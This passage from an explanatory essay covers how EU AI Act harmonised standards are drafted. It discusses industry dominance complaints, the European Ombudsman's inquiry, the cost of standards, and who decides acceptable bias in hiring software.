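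Better evidence would not be very hard to produce. A regulator could assign auditors at random, as in Gujarat. A large buyer with 200 suppliers could pick half of them at random, require those to be certified a year before the rest, and run the same tests on all the suppliers' agents before and after. With a common definition of an incident, buyers would learn more from even a few years of such data than from another survey of managers' intentions.

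### Who writes the standards

Critics object to how the standards are made as well as to what they achieve. Their least disputed complaint is that drafting is slow. But when the European Commission reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act in February 2025, it found problems with their structure and scope, how detailed the technical requirements were, and how the standards fitted together, so publishing those drafts on time would have given providers unclear rules sooner. In the standards' favor, Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards had given the company structure, while prescriptive laws struggled to keep pace.

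In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting of the standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September.

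The Commission replied in February 2026 that it held no official statistics on the experts' backgrounds. On the drafting committee's internal platform, it could see only which national standards body had appointed each expert, and the code of conduct forbids participants in certain circumstances to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also argued that industry must play a central part because the work is highly technical and companies are the main users of the standards.

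A head count is weak evidence of balance, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant with industry clients. The complainant wanted to find out whether this was the case. Attendance also takes time and money, and a company with ten specialists on its payroll can follow every draft. To try to narrow the gap, the EU grants a total of about €4.2 million a year to the four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. That money covers their standards work on all subjects. Some of these organisations have real influence. The small-business body, for example, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management.

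In April the European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission's president that important issues remained. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) explains that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but had not ruled on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

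The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had meaningfully reviewed the standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. The outcome clears the Commission's conduct but does not show that the drafting was balanced. The Ombudsman also suggested more openness, but its suggestions do not oblige CEN and CENELEC to publish anything.

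Price is another barrier. A rejected applicant who wanted to check whether an audit had followed the rules in ISO/IEC 42006 would have to pay ISO 159 Swiss francs for that standard alone. Standards bodies say that sales help fund their work. In the EU, the 2024 court ruling offers a partial way around the price. The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only after the Commission has cited it. On that reasoning, the public can now request EN 18286 but not the working papers behind the draft on bias. Anyone can comment on a draft during its public enquiry, but by then the draft already contains most of the important choices.

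The deepest objection concerns fundamental rights. Technical committees are used to setting limits such as the maximum temperature of a hair dryer, but a committee on AI may have to decide how much inequality is acceptable in a shortlist. The European Commission (2025) conceded that including fundamental rights in product safety law might appear to be a new challenge. It pointed out that its request to the standards bodies called for expertise in fundamental rights, and that many more rights specialists take part than in other product safety work.

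More specialists will improve the drafts, but someone must still decide how much inequality in hiring is acceptable. Under the checklist the Commission uses to assess harmonised standards, tests should be reproducible and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. If the bias standard sets a minimum selection-rate ratio, unelected experts will have made the decision. If it lets each provider choose the ratio, the software company will decide, and the standard is unlikely to meet the checklist. After the Commission has cited a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. Job applicants cannot object this way, so they depend on a parliament or government noticing how a number in a technical document affects them.
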